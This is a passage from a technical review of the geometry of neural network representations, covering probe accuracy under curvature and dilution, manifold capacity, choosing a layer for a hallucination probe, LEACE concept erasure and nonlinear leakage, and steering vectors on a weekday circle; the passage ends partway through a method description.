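### How curvature brings classes closer together

Curvature can still weaken a probe by shortening the straight-line distance between two classes. Hai and Li worked out by how much on a sphere. Let the sphere have curvature κ, and therefore radius 1/√κ, and let the centres of the two classes be a distance r apart along its surface. Seen from the middle of the sphere, the centres are separated by an angle of r divided by the radius, or √κ r. Half the straight line between them is the radius times the sine of half that angle, so the whole line, or chord, has length

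c(r) = (2/√κ) sin(√κ r/2).

The same formula holds on the weekday circle, where κ = 1, and converts the arc lengths given earlier into straight-line distances. For small r, the chord is almost as long as the arc. As r increases, the chord grows more and more slowly and can never exceed the diameter, 2/√κ.

The next step turns the chord into an AUC. Suppose that the probe's scores along the chord have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each class. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then also normal, with mean c(r) and variance 2σ². The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

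AUC = Φ(c(r) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Replacing the chord with the diameter gives a ceiling:

AUC ≤ Φ(√2 / (√κ σ)).

The following table gives the ceiling for σ = 1. The last column shows the AUC for a straight line as long as the longest path on the sphere, which is half a circumference.

| Curvature κ | Radius | Longest chord | Ceiling on AUC | AUC on the straightened path |
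|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The ceiling falls quickly, but so does the last column, because a more strongly curved sphere is also smaller. The bend itself accounts only for the difference between the two columns, at most 0.11 here. The ceiling depends on √κ σ, the size of the noise relative to the radius. Multiplying all activations by ten divides √κ by ten and multiplies σ by ten, so the ceiling stays the same. We therefore can't predict anything about a probe from a curvature value without the matching noise level.

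A rough calculation for the real weekday circle suggests that scatter matters much more than the bend. With the scatter that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B (σ = 0.65 on a circle of radius 1), the AUC is 0.83 for two neighbouring days and 0.983 for days three steps apart. If the arc between the days were straight, these values would be 0.84 and 0.998. Reducing the scatter to 0.23, the amount left after Gupta and colleagues removed the shared context shift, raises the AUC for neighbouring days to 0.996.

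The formulas rest on three assumptions. The curvature must be constant, as on a sphere. The ceiling does not hold for the spindle-shaped surface described earlier, because its tips are too far apart. The classes must also be compact. Hai and Li require τ√d √κ to be at most 1/3, where τ is the spread along the surface and d is the surface's dimension. The third assumption is that σ is known. Hai and Li knew it for their artificial data but did not estimate it for any language model, so they could not calculate a ceiling for a real concept.

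### Readers that follow the surface

The chord formula predicted AUC well on artificial spheres. Hai and Li scored points along the true best direction for a range of curvatures and distances, and the AUC differed from the prediction by 0.004 on average and 0.013 at most. The prediction is also robust to errors in the curvature estimate. Changing κ by 30% moved the predicted AUC by a median of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.021.

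Hai and Li tested whether a nonlinear probe can recover what the chord loses. They trained a kernel classifier and a small neural network on the same spheres, with noise in every direction of the surrounding space. They also built an "oracle" that knew the true sphere, moved each point to the sphere's surface and compared exact distances along it. In the cases where the chord formula and the straightened path differed by more than 0.02 AUC, all with κ = 4, the kernel classifier and the network did no better than the linear probe, and the oracle scored within 0.002 of it. In one case, the linear probe scored 0.933 and the oracle 0.934.

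If the noise is equally strong in all directions, each class forms a round cloud. The best boundary between two round clouds of the same size is the flat one halfway between their centres, whatever surface the centres lie on.

Hai and Li suggest that a reader that follows the surface could still gain if the noise ran only along the surface. Their own formula implies otherwise. Noise along the surface meets the chord at an angle, so only τ cos(√κ r/2) of it affects the linear score. The chord divided by this noise is

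(2/√κ) tan(√κ r/2) / τ,

which is never less than r/τ, the value for a straightened path, because tan x is at least x. To the accuracy of the approximation, the linear probe loses nothing in this case either. For two compact classes, then, curvature gives little reason to switch to a nonlinear probe. A nonlinear probe has far more to gain when the classes interleave, as Monday, Wednesday and Friday do with the other days.

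### Sentences that do not mention the concept

Hai and Li's language-model experiments show a large drop in probe performance that curvature cannot explain. They tested six models, which were BERT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2. For each of the four attributes whose dimension they had estimated, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker such as "man" or "woman". They averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens at a middle layer and trained a regularised linear probe on the averages.

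When every sentence had a marker, the probe's AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. In a second test, only 30% of 300 sentences had a marker, and the rest used neutral words such as "person" and received random labels. The AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Both tests used the same kind of model, layer and marked sentences, so any curvature that could have hurt the probe was already present in the first test.

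Counting pairs of sentences explains the drop. Let α be the share of marked sentences, which Hai and Li call the purity, and let s be the distance between the two class means in units of the scatter within a class. Suppose also that neutral sentences lie halfway between the classes. The best possible AUC is then

α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2.

The measured separations s were between 8 and 40, so both values of Φ are practically 1. At α = 0.3, both sentences have a marker in 9% of pairs, and the probe orders these pairs correctly. In another 42%, only one sentence has a marker, and the probe also orders these correctly because the neutral sentence scores in between. In the remaining 49%, neither sentence has a marker, so the probe is right half the time by chance. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. The real probes were 0.03 to 0.08 less accurate,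 which the researchers attribute to the small training set.

Under these assumptions, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can perform better than the formula predicts. Nonlinear probes did not help in practice either. Over 72 combinations of model, attribute and purity, the kernel classifier's AUC was lower than the linear probe's by a median of 0.068, and the neural network's was lower by a median of 0.015.

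Sample size sets another limit. If fewer than about 5 or 6% of 300 test sentences have a marker, even a perfect separation between the classes is too diluted for a significance test to detect reliably. An AUC near 0.5 on such data does not show whether the model represents the concept.

The neutral sentences carried some gender information, although the formula assumes they carry none. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences also ranked neutral sentences about professions by the gender stereotypically linked to the job, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. This didn't affect the main results because the neutral sentences had random labels, but labels in ordinary text may well follow stereotypes. When the labels matched the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC at low purity levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5.

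### Class separation and the variance spectrum

Hai and Li also compared two quantities that might predict which concepts are harder to read. One, which needs no labels, is the variance along the top principal direction minus the average variance per direction, divided by the total variance. In theory it should rise with class separation and fall with curvature. It failed on real activations, where directions unrelated to the concept can have the most variance. Among concepts measured at the same purity, its rank correlation with the probe's AUC was between −0.34 and 0.36.

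The separation s did much better. When measured on fully marked sentences, its rank correlation with the AUC was 0.85 at 30% purity and 0.76 at 50%. This is useful when clean examples are available but the real data are diluted. However, s requires labels and already measures how well a linear probe can work, so the result mostly shows that a probe's performance on clean data predicts its performance on diluted data. The concepts also differed little in difficulty at 30% purity, where the best and worst AUCs were only 0.06 apart.

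Combining the label-free index with the purity formula gave a rank correlation of 0.88 over 72 combinations. Purity could account for much of this correlation, because the formula takes it as an input. With the three purity levels used, purity alone would give a rank correlation of at least 0.94 if the AUCs at different levels did not overlap.

Anyone who uses s should estimate it on split data. In a test with 768 dimensions, 300 points and no true difference between the classes, the ordinary estimate was 3.24. Estimating the difference between the means separately on two halves of the data reduced this to 0.50. The choice of sentences also affects s. Rewriting the template sentences in more natural language cut it roughly in half, although the AUC stayed at 0.98 or above.

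### Manifold capacity

The separation s describes two Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Manifold capacity extends the idea to clouds of any shape. It grew out of perceptron capacity, which, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) recounts, is the number of points per dimension that a linear classifier can typically separate under random labels. This capacity is 2. For example, a line in the plane has three adjustable numbers, two weights and a constant. By Cover's formula, it can produce exactly half of the 64 possible labellings of six points, which is two points per adjustable number. For seven points, one for each day of the week, the share drops to 34%.

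To apply this to whole classes, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, project the activations onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension N is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat cut still separates the classes in at least half of the projections. The capacity for P classes is P/N, so classes that are easy to separate have a high capacity. The critical dimension is tied to geometry by the formula

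N = P × D / (Ψ (1 + 1/R²)).

D is the effective dimension of the classes. R is their effective radius, the size of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Ψ, called utility, is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a network compresses a class without making it easier to separate. All three give more weight to the points that most affect the boundary.

For two classes with effective dimension D = 10, radius R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the critical dimension is 11.1. Halving the radius lowers it to 4.4, while doubling the effective dimension instead raises it to 22.2. In real data, D, R and Ψ usually change together.

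The formula has no term for curvature. The theory replaces each class with its convex hull, so a bend matters only if it changes the hull's size or dimension. If one class curves around another, its hull covers the other class and no flat cut can separate them. For the same reason, no flat cut separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days on the circle.

A similar theory covers probes that estimate numbers. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) calculates how many clouds of activations, each with its own numerical label, a linear regression can fit within a given error. In its model of spherical clouds, this capacity falls as the clouds grow relative to the spread of their centres.

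### Capacity while a model reasons

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) measured capacity while Ministral 3 8B Reasoning worked step by step through 256 logical expressions, each a tree of AND, OR and XOR operations on true and false values. The full trees had 31 operations, and the model got every step right in 98% of these trees. At fixed points in the written solution, the researchers grouped the activations by the correct value of one operation and calculated the capacity for separating "true" from "false".

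The capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell. It rose again, though less, when the model needed the result for a later operation. This second rise persisted when the researchers stopped the model from restating earlier results at that point, so it did not simply reflect words the model was about to write. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task about whether applicants met a set of criteria.

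Trained linear probes could still read the earlier result with more than 90% accuracy while the model was working on the next two operations, even though the result's capacity had fallen almost to the level for random labels. For 256 points, that level is only about 0.016, or 2/128, because random labels need about 128 dimensions by Cover's formula. Chun and colleagues interpret the gap between probe accuracy and capacity as the difference between information the model retains and information it has arranged for immediate use.

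The two methods measure different things, which is enough to explain the gap. Capacity depends on how often random projections keep the classes apart, while a trained probe can find the few directions in the full space that separate them. A reliable signal in a few directions can therefore give high probe accuracy and low capacity. Predicting probe failure from low capacity would have been wrong in these cases.

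Intrinsic dimension did not track the changes either. Both the TwoNN estimate and a measure based on the variance spectrum stayed around 10 throughout the solution.

### Capacity and new classes

Chou and colleagues used the components of capacity to predict whether a probe would work on classes that a network had never seen. They trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using many training settings. They froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to recognise the classes of another dataset. Networks with similar accuracy on the original classes had widely different accuracy on the new ones. Those with a higher effective dimension and utility on the original classes generally did better on the new ones.

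For effective dimension, this reverses the relationship in the capacity formula. A low dimension makes the original classes easier to separate, but it may mean that the network has discarded features that other classes need. Whether a high dimension helps a probe therefore depends on what the probe has to detect. The rule applies only when comparing networks of similar accuracy, because untrained networks have a high dimension but generalise poorly. It did not extend to blurred or noisy images of the original classes, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

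Chou and colleagues next applied the rule to 20 published image models, each available with older weights and with newer weights that score higher on ImageNet, the dataset used to train them. For 14 of the models, dimension and utility gave the same prediction of which weights would transfer better. Over nine new datasets, this prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The researchers contrast this with 37% for ImageNet accuracy, but that figure corresponds to 67 of 180 comparisons, which cover all 20 models. A fairer baseline is always choosing the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). The rule chose the older weights for 13 of the 14 models, so most of its success could come from the newer training methods being worse for transfer in general. All the models were image classifiers, so it remains open whether the rule holds for language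 models.

### Choosing a layer for a hallucination probe

A more direct test of geometric diagnostics is to use them to choose which layer to probe. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was false. Their main probe was a small neural network, not a linear probe, and took the activation at the last token of the answer as input. The best layer varied considerably between models and datasets.

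Several rules for picking the layer were compared. One chose the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN. Another chose the layer with the lowest average turning angle along the path from token to token. The non-geometric rules included training a probe at every layer and choosing the layer whose probe had the lowest validation loss.

Dimension often peaked once in the middle layers and again, higher, near the output. The layer with the highest dimension was often too late. The researchers therefore proposed using the first "effective" peak. Their procedure scans the layers in order and skips a peak if the dimension climbs steadily to a higher value within the next few layers, usually seven. The table gives the average AUC over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, for instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B:

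| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Lowest turning angle | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.7250 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| First effective peak in dimension | 0.7253 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

The first effective peak had the best average in every column, but on questions it barely beat validation loss. The two nearly tied on average for Llama, though the peak's AUC was 0.021 higher on one dataset and 0.035 lower on another. In the smallest model tested, Llama-3.2-1B, validation loss was slightly better on average. The peak had a clearer advantage on summaries, and it took about 10 seconds to compute for all the layers, compared with 30 for validation loss. The time saved is small for anyone who already has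 the labelled data, which the final probe needs anyway.

Wang and colleagues designed the rule after seeing how dimension varied across layers on these question-answering datasets, so the summaries are a fairer test of it. They also compared linear probes in Llama-3.1-8B at the selected layer and the three layers on either side. The selected layer was best on three of the five question-answering datasets and within about 0.002 AUC of the best on the other two. This supports the rule's choice among these seven layers, but the comparison does not cover the rest of the network.

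The choice of token made a much larger difference than the choice between the two best rules. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, repeating or contradicting itself. When the first effective peak was used to select the layer, reading the activation at the end of the first sentence instead of at the last token raised the average AUC on questions from 0.725 to 0.875. The intrinsic dimension at the selected layers hardly changed, but class separation increased. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance rose from 0.0013 to 0.0185.

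## Predicting whether concept erasure will leave the concept recoverable

A linear probe succeeds if it finds one flat boundary that separates the classes. Concept erasure is harder because it must remove everything a later probe could use. LEACE does this for linear probes. Whether a nonlinear probe can still recover the concept depends on how the classes differ after LEACE equalizes their means. Curvature is only one possible source of those differences.

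### How LEACE works

LEACE starts from a set of activations h with labels, say 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. For a yes-or-no concept, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations, and the cross-covariance c between each coordinate and the label. If a share p of the labels are 1, then c = p(1−p)(μ₁ − μ₀), so c points from one class mean to the other.
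2. Whiten the activations by computing Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ). The difference between the class means now points along q = Σ^(−1/2)c.
3. Project each whitened activation onto q to find the part of it that lies in that direction.
4. Map this part back to the original coordinates with Σ^(1/2) and subtract it from the activation.

With P for the projection onto q, the edited activation is

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ).

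After erasure, the activations' cross-covariance with the label is c − Σ^(1/2)PΣ^(−1/2)c. Since Σ^(−1/2)c is q, P leaves it unchanged, and the result is c − c = 0. The class means are therefore equal, which is the condition for linear guardedness. For a concept with K classes, LEACE removes at most K − 1 directions.

The whitening step in LEACE keeps the edit small. Suppose that two coordinates each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the classes differ only in the mean of the first. Setting the first coordinate to its overall mean would make the class means equal, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. This prediction also has the same mean in both classes, but the average squared change is 0.36.

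A fully trained linear probe must therefore have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. As He and colleagues point out, testing a probe on that data provides no evidence about leakage.

A variant called oracle LEACE also uses each activation's label during the edit. EleutherAI, the research group that maintains the LEACE code, warns that this can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers. For example, suppose an activation is 1 for two thirds of class A and one third of class B, and 0 otherwise. The best guess at the class is right two thirds of the time. Subtracting each class's mean moves class A's values to −0.67 and 0.33 and class B's to −0.33 and 0.67. Both means are now 0, but every value identifies its class.

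### Erasing the weekend from the weekday circle

To erase "weekend" from the weekday circle, rotate it as before, with the weekend at the far right. The weekend days then have their mean at (0.90, 0) and the working days at (−0.36, 0). The seven points vary equally in all directions, so whitening only rescales them, and LEACE removes the horizontal axis. Only the vertical positions remain:

| Days | Vertical position | Class |
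|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0 | Working day |
| Saturday, Sunday | −0.43, 0.43 | Weekend |
| Thursday, Tuesday | −0.78, 0.78 | Working day |
| Friday, Monday | −0.97, 0.97 | Working day |

Both classes have mean 0, so no linear reader beats a constant guess. But the rule "weekend if the absolute value is between 0.2 and 0.6" is right for all seven days. Scatter makes this leak harder to use. If weekend and working days are equally common and the vertical positions have normal scatter, the best possible reader is right about 75% of the time when the scatter is 0.23 and about 59% when it is 0.65.

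Erasing the day itself, with seven labels instead of two, gives a different result on the same circle. LEACE then removes both axes and moves every day to the centre, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can recover anything. The points, and their curvature, dimension and distortion ratios, were identical in the two cases. A diagnostic that ignores the labels would therefore make the same prediction for both and be wrong about one of them.

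After LEACE erases "weekend", the concept may be easier to recover from real weekday activations than from an ideal circle. If the mean activations for the seven days span six dimensions, LEACE removes one dimension and usually leaves seven separate clusters in the other five. A nonlinear classifier can then learn which two clusters are the weekend. The same can happen with any concept that groups several distinct clusters under one label, even if the clusters don't lie on a curve.

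### What decides whether a concept leaks

After erasure makes the class means equal, some classifier can still recover the concept if the classes' distributions differ in other ways, such as spread, shape or number of clusters.

A concept can also remain recoverable after erasure when the data has no curvature. For example, two classes could have normal distributions centred on the same point, one with standard deviation 1 in every direction and the other with standard deviation 3. The class means are equal, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged. A classifier that uses distance from the centre identifies the class with 74% accuracy in one dimension and 99% in ten. With 768 independent directions, even a 10% difference in standard deviation allows about 97% accuracy. The directions in real activations are correlated, so the effect would be weaker.

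These examples show the limits of what each geometric measure can predict. A distortion ratio describes the path between two points and doesn't measure what remains after erasure. In a dataset containing only Monday and Thursday, for example, the two ideal points have a ratio of 1.335 on the circle, yet LEACE moves both to the same place. Local dimension is more useful if a researcher estimates it separately for each class after erasure. If the dimensions differed, the distributions would too, and some reader could exploit the difference. Equal dimensions would not rule out a leak, as the two normal distributions show.

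Curvature has a direct connection to leakage when the concept is a number t that varies along a single arc. Near the middle of the arc, the activation is approximately

h(t) = t·u + ½κt²·n,

where u points along the arc, n points in the direction in which it bends, and κ here is the curvature 1/R. If the values of t are spread symmetrically around 0, then t² is uncorrelated with t. LEACE therefore removes only u and leaves ½κt², the height that the sagitta estimator measures. A nonlinear reader can recover the size of t from this height, but not its sign. For an arc of the unit circle extending half a radian on either side, the height ranges from 0 to 0.12. Noise of 0.02 would leave it readable, while noise of 0.65 would almost completely hide it. A straight segment would leave no height to read.

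For such a concept, we could predict leakage from the curvature, the range of values and the noise. None of the erasure studies discussed here tests whether curvature, local dimension or distortion predicts leakage.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a more general measure that compares the classes directly. It uses a similarity function that is high for nearby activations, adds the average similarity within each class, and subtracts twice the average similarity between classes. With a suitable similarity function, such as a Gaussian, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Comparing the MMD after erasure with its value under shuffled labels tests for any remaining difference between the classes, linear or nonlinear, though the test can miss a small difference when data is limited.

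### How much nonlinear readers recover

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured how well small neural networks could recover a concept after LEACE. They used GloVe word vectors, BERT representations of online biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, and representations of tweets from the DIAL dataset, where the "race" label records whether a tweet is written in African-American or Standard American English.

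| Data and concept | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy after LEACE | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, male or female association | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |
| Bias in Bios, gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| DIAL, race | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

In each case, over 90% of the networks' advantage over guessing survived.

The GloVe result is surprising because the gender labels came from each word's position along a single direction. If the word vectors had a normal distribution, LEACE would have left only variation independent of that position, and the networks could have done no better than chance. So the word vectors must depart from a normal distribution in a way that depends on gender. Either curvature or a spread that changes along the gender direction could cause this, and Saillenfest and Lemberger did not distinguish between them.

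Their own method, LEOPARD, keeps a chosen number of dimensions and discards the rest, searching for the projection that minimises the MMD between classes. It works better after LEACE has removed the difference in means. On the BERT representations, which have 768 dimensions, the two together gave these results:

| Erasure | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
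| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Bringing accuracy in predicting gender close to chance required removing more than 600 dimensions. The information about gender that remains after linear erasure is evidently spread across many directions, whereas information about the weekday would be confined to the few directions that contain the weekday circle.

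*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) replaces projection with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each activation into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept's label. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for statistical dependence between the code and the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code can drop the concept and keep everything else.

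If the code is independent of the concept, no method can recover the concept from it. If the decoder also reconstructs every activation exactly, the code keeps as much other information as any code independent of the concept could. The proof of this second claim assumes that the other information is independent of the concept, which is not true of profession and gender. Training on a finite sample also doesn't guarantee independence or exact reconstruction. Whether the method works therefore has to be tested empirically, as with LEOPARD.

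Simai and colleagues reduced gender accuracy to about 56% on BERT representations of the biographies while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator, the strongest earlier method they tested, kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. Their method left gender accuracy at around 63% and profession accuracy at 81% for Llama-3.2-1B.

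These scores come from a more demanding test than Saillenfest and Lemberger's. Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers, trained it three times from different starting points and reported the highest accuracy as the leakage. They also trained each eraser with five random seeds and reported the run with the best overall trade-off, so a typical run may do worse.

The 512-number code is suitable for a separate classifier, but a language model can't use it directly. Decoding such codes back into Qwen2.5-7B during text generation raised perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is under the original model) from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. A larger code, trained on more token positions, reduced perplexity to 10.9.

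### When two concepts share a direction

Erasure can also fail by damaging a second concept. Suppose that a network represents concepts A and B along directions u and v, both of length 1, with cosine ρ between them. Projecting out v removes B, but reduces the squared length of A's direction to 1 − ρ². Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, work out the price of keeping A intact. Any linear map P that sends v to zero and leaves u unchanged must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

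1/√(1 − ρ²).

P maps the vector u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²), to u, which has length 1. It therefore stretches that vector by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.15 for ρ = 0.5, 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. Noise in that direction grows by the same factor. If u and v point in the same or exactly opposite directions, no linear map can remove one concept and keep the other.

Samanta and colleagues tested the opposite-direction case in 30 small autoencoders that compressed 16 features into four dimensions. Applying LEACE erased B, lowering the AUC of the model's own output for B from 0.853 to 0.502. It also more than doubled the mean squared error for A, from 0.020 to 0.044. Both directions lay on the same straight line, so curvature did not contribute to the increase in error.

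Two concepts can also interfere because their labels are correlated. He et al. studied chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung were much more likely to have a chest tube. Let β be the share of tube patients with a collapsed lung minus the share of other patients with one. Suppose a linear score rises by g for a collapsed lung and changes by a for a tube. The average difference between patients with and without a tube is then βg + a. Erasing the tube concept with LEACE makes this difference zero, so a must equal −βg. If β = 0.6 and g = 1, patients with a tube score 0.6 lower than patients with the same diagnosis but no tube. A linear reader can therefore detect the tube within each diagnosis group, but not across all patients.

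He and colleagues prove this conflict in general. When the two labels are associated, LEACE must either remove the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the tube linearly readable among patients with the same diagnosis. In their X-ray data, the tube remained detectable within diagnosis groups after erasure, even though a classifier applied across all patients detected it less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone. Their variant of LEACE equalises the means within each diagnosis group instead. It recovered most of the accuracy for the diagnosis that ordinary LEACE had lost, while keeping leakage within groups close to LEACE's level.

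Damage to the second concept is easier to predict than the leak. He and colleagues derived a formula that estimates this damage from statistics of the unedited activations, and its estimates tracked the actual damage across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the damage directly. They record how much a probe for one concept improves on the best constant guess, erase another concept with LEACE, and record the improvement again. The interference score is the share of the improvement lost. For example, a probe that explained 80% of the variance before erasure and 60% afterwards would score 0.25. The topology in the title refers to how these scores relate many concepts to each other, not to the shape of the activations.

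### Recovery at later layers

A concept erased at one layer may become recoverable at a later one. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) examined AION-1, which estimates a galaxy's redshift (an indicator of its distance) from images and brightness measurements. After the first of the encoder's 12 blocks, they averaged the activations over all tokens and used a linear probe to predict how far the galaxy's light spreads. The probe explained 90.3% of the variance, and LEACE reduced this to zero. Immediately after the attention step of the second block, a new linear probe explained 90.9%, almost the same as the 91.2% without erasure.

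LEACE reduced the share of the variance in redshift that a probe could explain at the end of the encoder from 91.8% to 86.5%. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels reduced it by only 1.1 percentage points, so the later copy of the information did not fully replace what LEACE had removed.

The averaging may explain the recovery. Suppose two tokens hold s and −s, where s is the value of a property. Their average is always 0, so a linear probe on the average can't detect the property. If attention gives the tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.4s, and the property is linearly readable again. Alternatively, the second block's nonlinear steps may have recovered information that was present but not linearly readable. Zhang and colleagues' result does not show which of these happened.

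A model can also recover an erased concept from tokens that were not edited. Simai and colleagues report that later attention to unmodified positions partly undoes edits to earlier blocks, so they intervened just before the output. *LEACE* addresses recovery with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn and fits each eraser to activations already changed by the earlier erasures. This prevents linear recovery at each edited layer on the fitting data, but still allows nonlinear recovery.

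A curvature estimate at the erased layer contains no information about attention weights or later layers, so it could at best predict whether the concept is recoverable at that layer.

### Checking the erasure directly

The most reliable way to find a leak is to try to read the concept after erasure:

1. Fit the eraser on one part of the data and apply it to the rest.
2. Train several new readers on the erased activations, including a linear probe, a kernel method or nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and a neural network from several starting points.
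3. Choose the best reader on validation data and report its score on separate test data.
4. Repeat the test within groups that share any label associated with the concept.
5. Let the model continue from the edited activations and train new readers at later layers, using individual tokens as well as averages.
6. Run the same readers on unedited activations, to confirm that they can learn the concept, and with shuffled labels, to find the score expected by chance.

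Testing erasure with several kinds of classifier matters because one may recover a concept that another misses. In one of Samanta and colleagues' experiments, after further training weakened a feature, a linear probe's AUC was only 0.508, but boosted trees still reached 0.718. Adding noise equal to 10% of the activations' typical size reduced the trees' AUC to 0.506, so the remaining signal was real but fragile. Scores near chance from every classifier are good evidence of erasure, although a stronger classifier might still recover the concept.

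The direct check also takes little computation. Simai and colleagues trained their eraser for 500 passes over the biographies in about nine minutes on one Nvidia H200 processor, and a reader is a smaller network that needs at most 200 passes. A geometric diagnostic saves little computation. For 10,000 activations of 512 numbers each, calculating all the pairwise distances once takes about a fifteenth of the arithmetic needed to train their five-layer reader. If the calculation were repeated for 100 flat controls, a distortion ratio would take more arithmetic than training that reader three times. Anyone who can fit LEACE also has the labels that the direct check requires. A geometric diagnostic would be more useful for choosing among many layers or concepts before fitting any erasers, but it would first have to predict the results of the direct check on concepts not used to design it.

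## Predicting whether a steering vector will fail on a curved representation

Steering is harder than probing because a steering vector has to move an activation to a place where the model behaves as intended, while a probe only has to separate two groups of activations. On a curved representation, a straight step may end in the wrong place or cross a region where activations never fall without steering. Whether this makes steering fail depends on where the activation starts, how long the step is and how later layers respond.

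### Steering the weekdays towards Thursday

To make a model say "Thursday", a researcher would typically subtract the mean of the other six days from Thursday. The seven days on the ideal circle add up to zero, so the mean of the other six is −1/6 of Thursday's position, and the steering vector is

v = 7/6 × (−0.901, 0.434) = (−1.051, 0.506).

Adding v to Monday, at (1, 0), gives (−0.051, 0.506). This point is nearest to Wednesday and only 0.51 from the centre. Adding 2v gives (−1.102, 1.012), which is nearest to Thursday, though still 17° short of its direction, at a radius of 1.50. The result is different for each starting day:

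| Starting day | Nearest day after adding v | Radius | Nearest day after adding 2v | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wednesday | 0.51 | Thursday | 1.50 |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | 1.36 | Thursday | 2.33 |
| Wednesday | Thursday | 1.95 | Thursday | 3.06 |
| Friday | Thursday | 1.95 | Thursday | 3.06 |
| Saturday | Friday | 1.36 | Thursday | 2.33 |
| Sunday | Friday | 0.51 | Thursday | 1.50 |

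The strength must be about 1.93 or more for all six days to end up nearest to Thursday, and at that strength they are all at least 1.42 from the centre. This overshoot is harmless if later layers respond mainly to direction, in which case 2v works from every day, but no single strength works if they respond to exact position. A short radius can signal doubt between two days, as it does in Llama-3.1-8B, so adding v to Monday might make the model unsure rather than wrong.

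The distortion ratio between two days does not predict how close adding v to one gets to the other. The ratio for the path to Thursday is 1.335 from Monday, 1.110 from Tuesday and 1.000 from Wednesday. After adding v, these days are 0.85, 0.98 and 1.11 away from Thursday, so Monday gets closest despite having the highest ratio. This happens because v points from the centre of the circle towards Thursday. Monday is on the far side of the circle, so v is within 13° of the direction from Monday to Thursday, but it is 64° off the direction from Wednesday.

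A vector made for one pair, Thursday minus Monday, takes Monday exactly to Thursday, so curvature affects only the intermediate strengths. At half strength, the activation is 0.22 from the centre, in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday. No fixed vector works for an instruction such as "three days later", because the change is a rotation and adding a fixed vector cannot rotate the circle. The seven differences between each day and the day three days later average to zero, so the difference of means is zero.

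### Steering along a fitted curve

If straight steps miss, a researcher can try to follow the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They edited activations at the last token after layer 28, in four steps:

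1. **Activation curve.** They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
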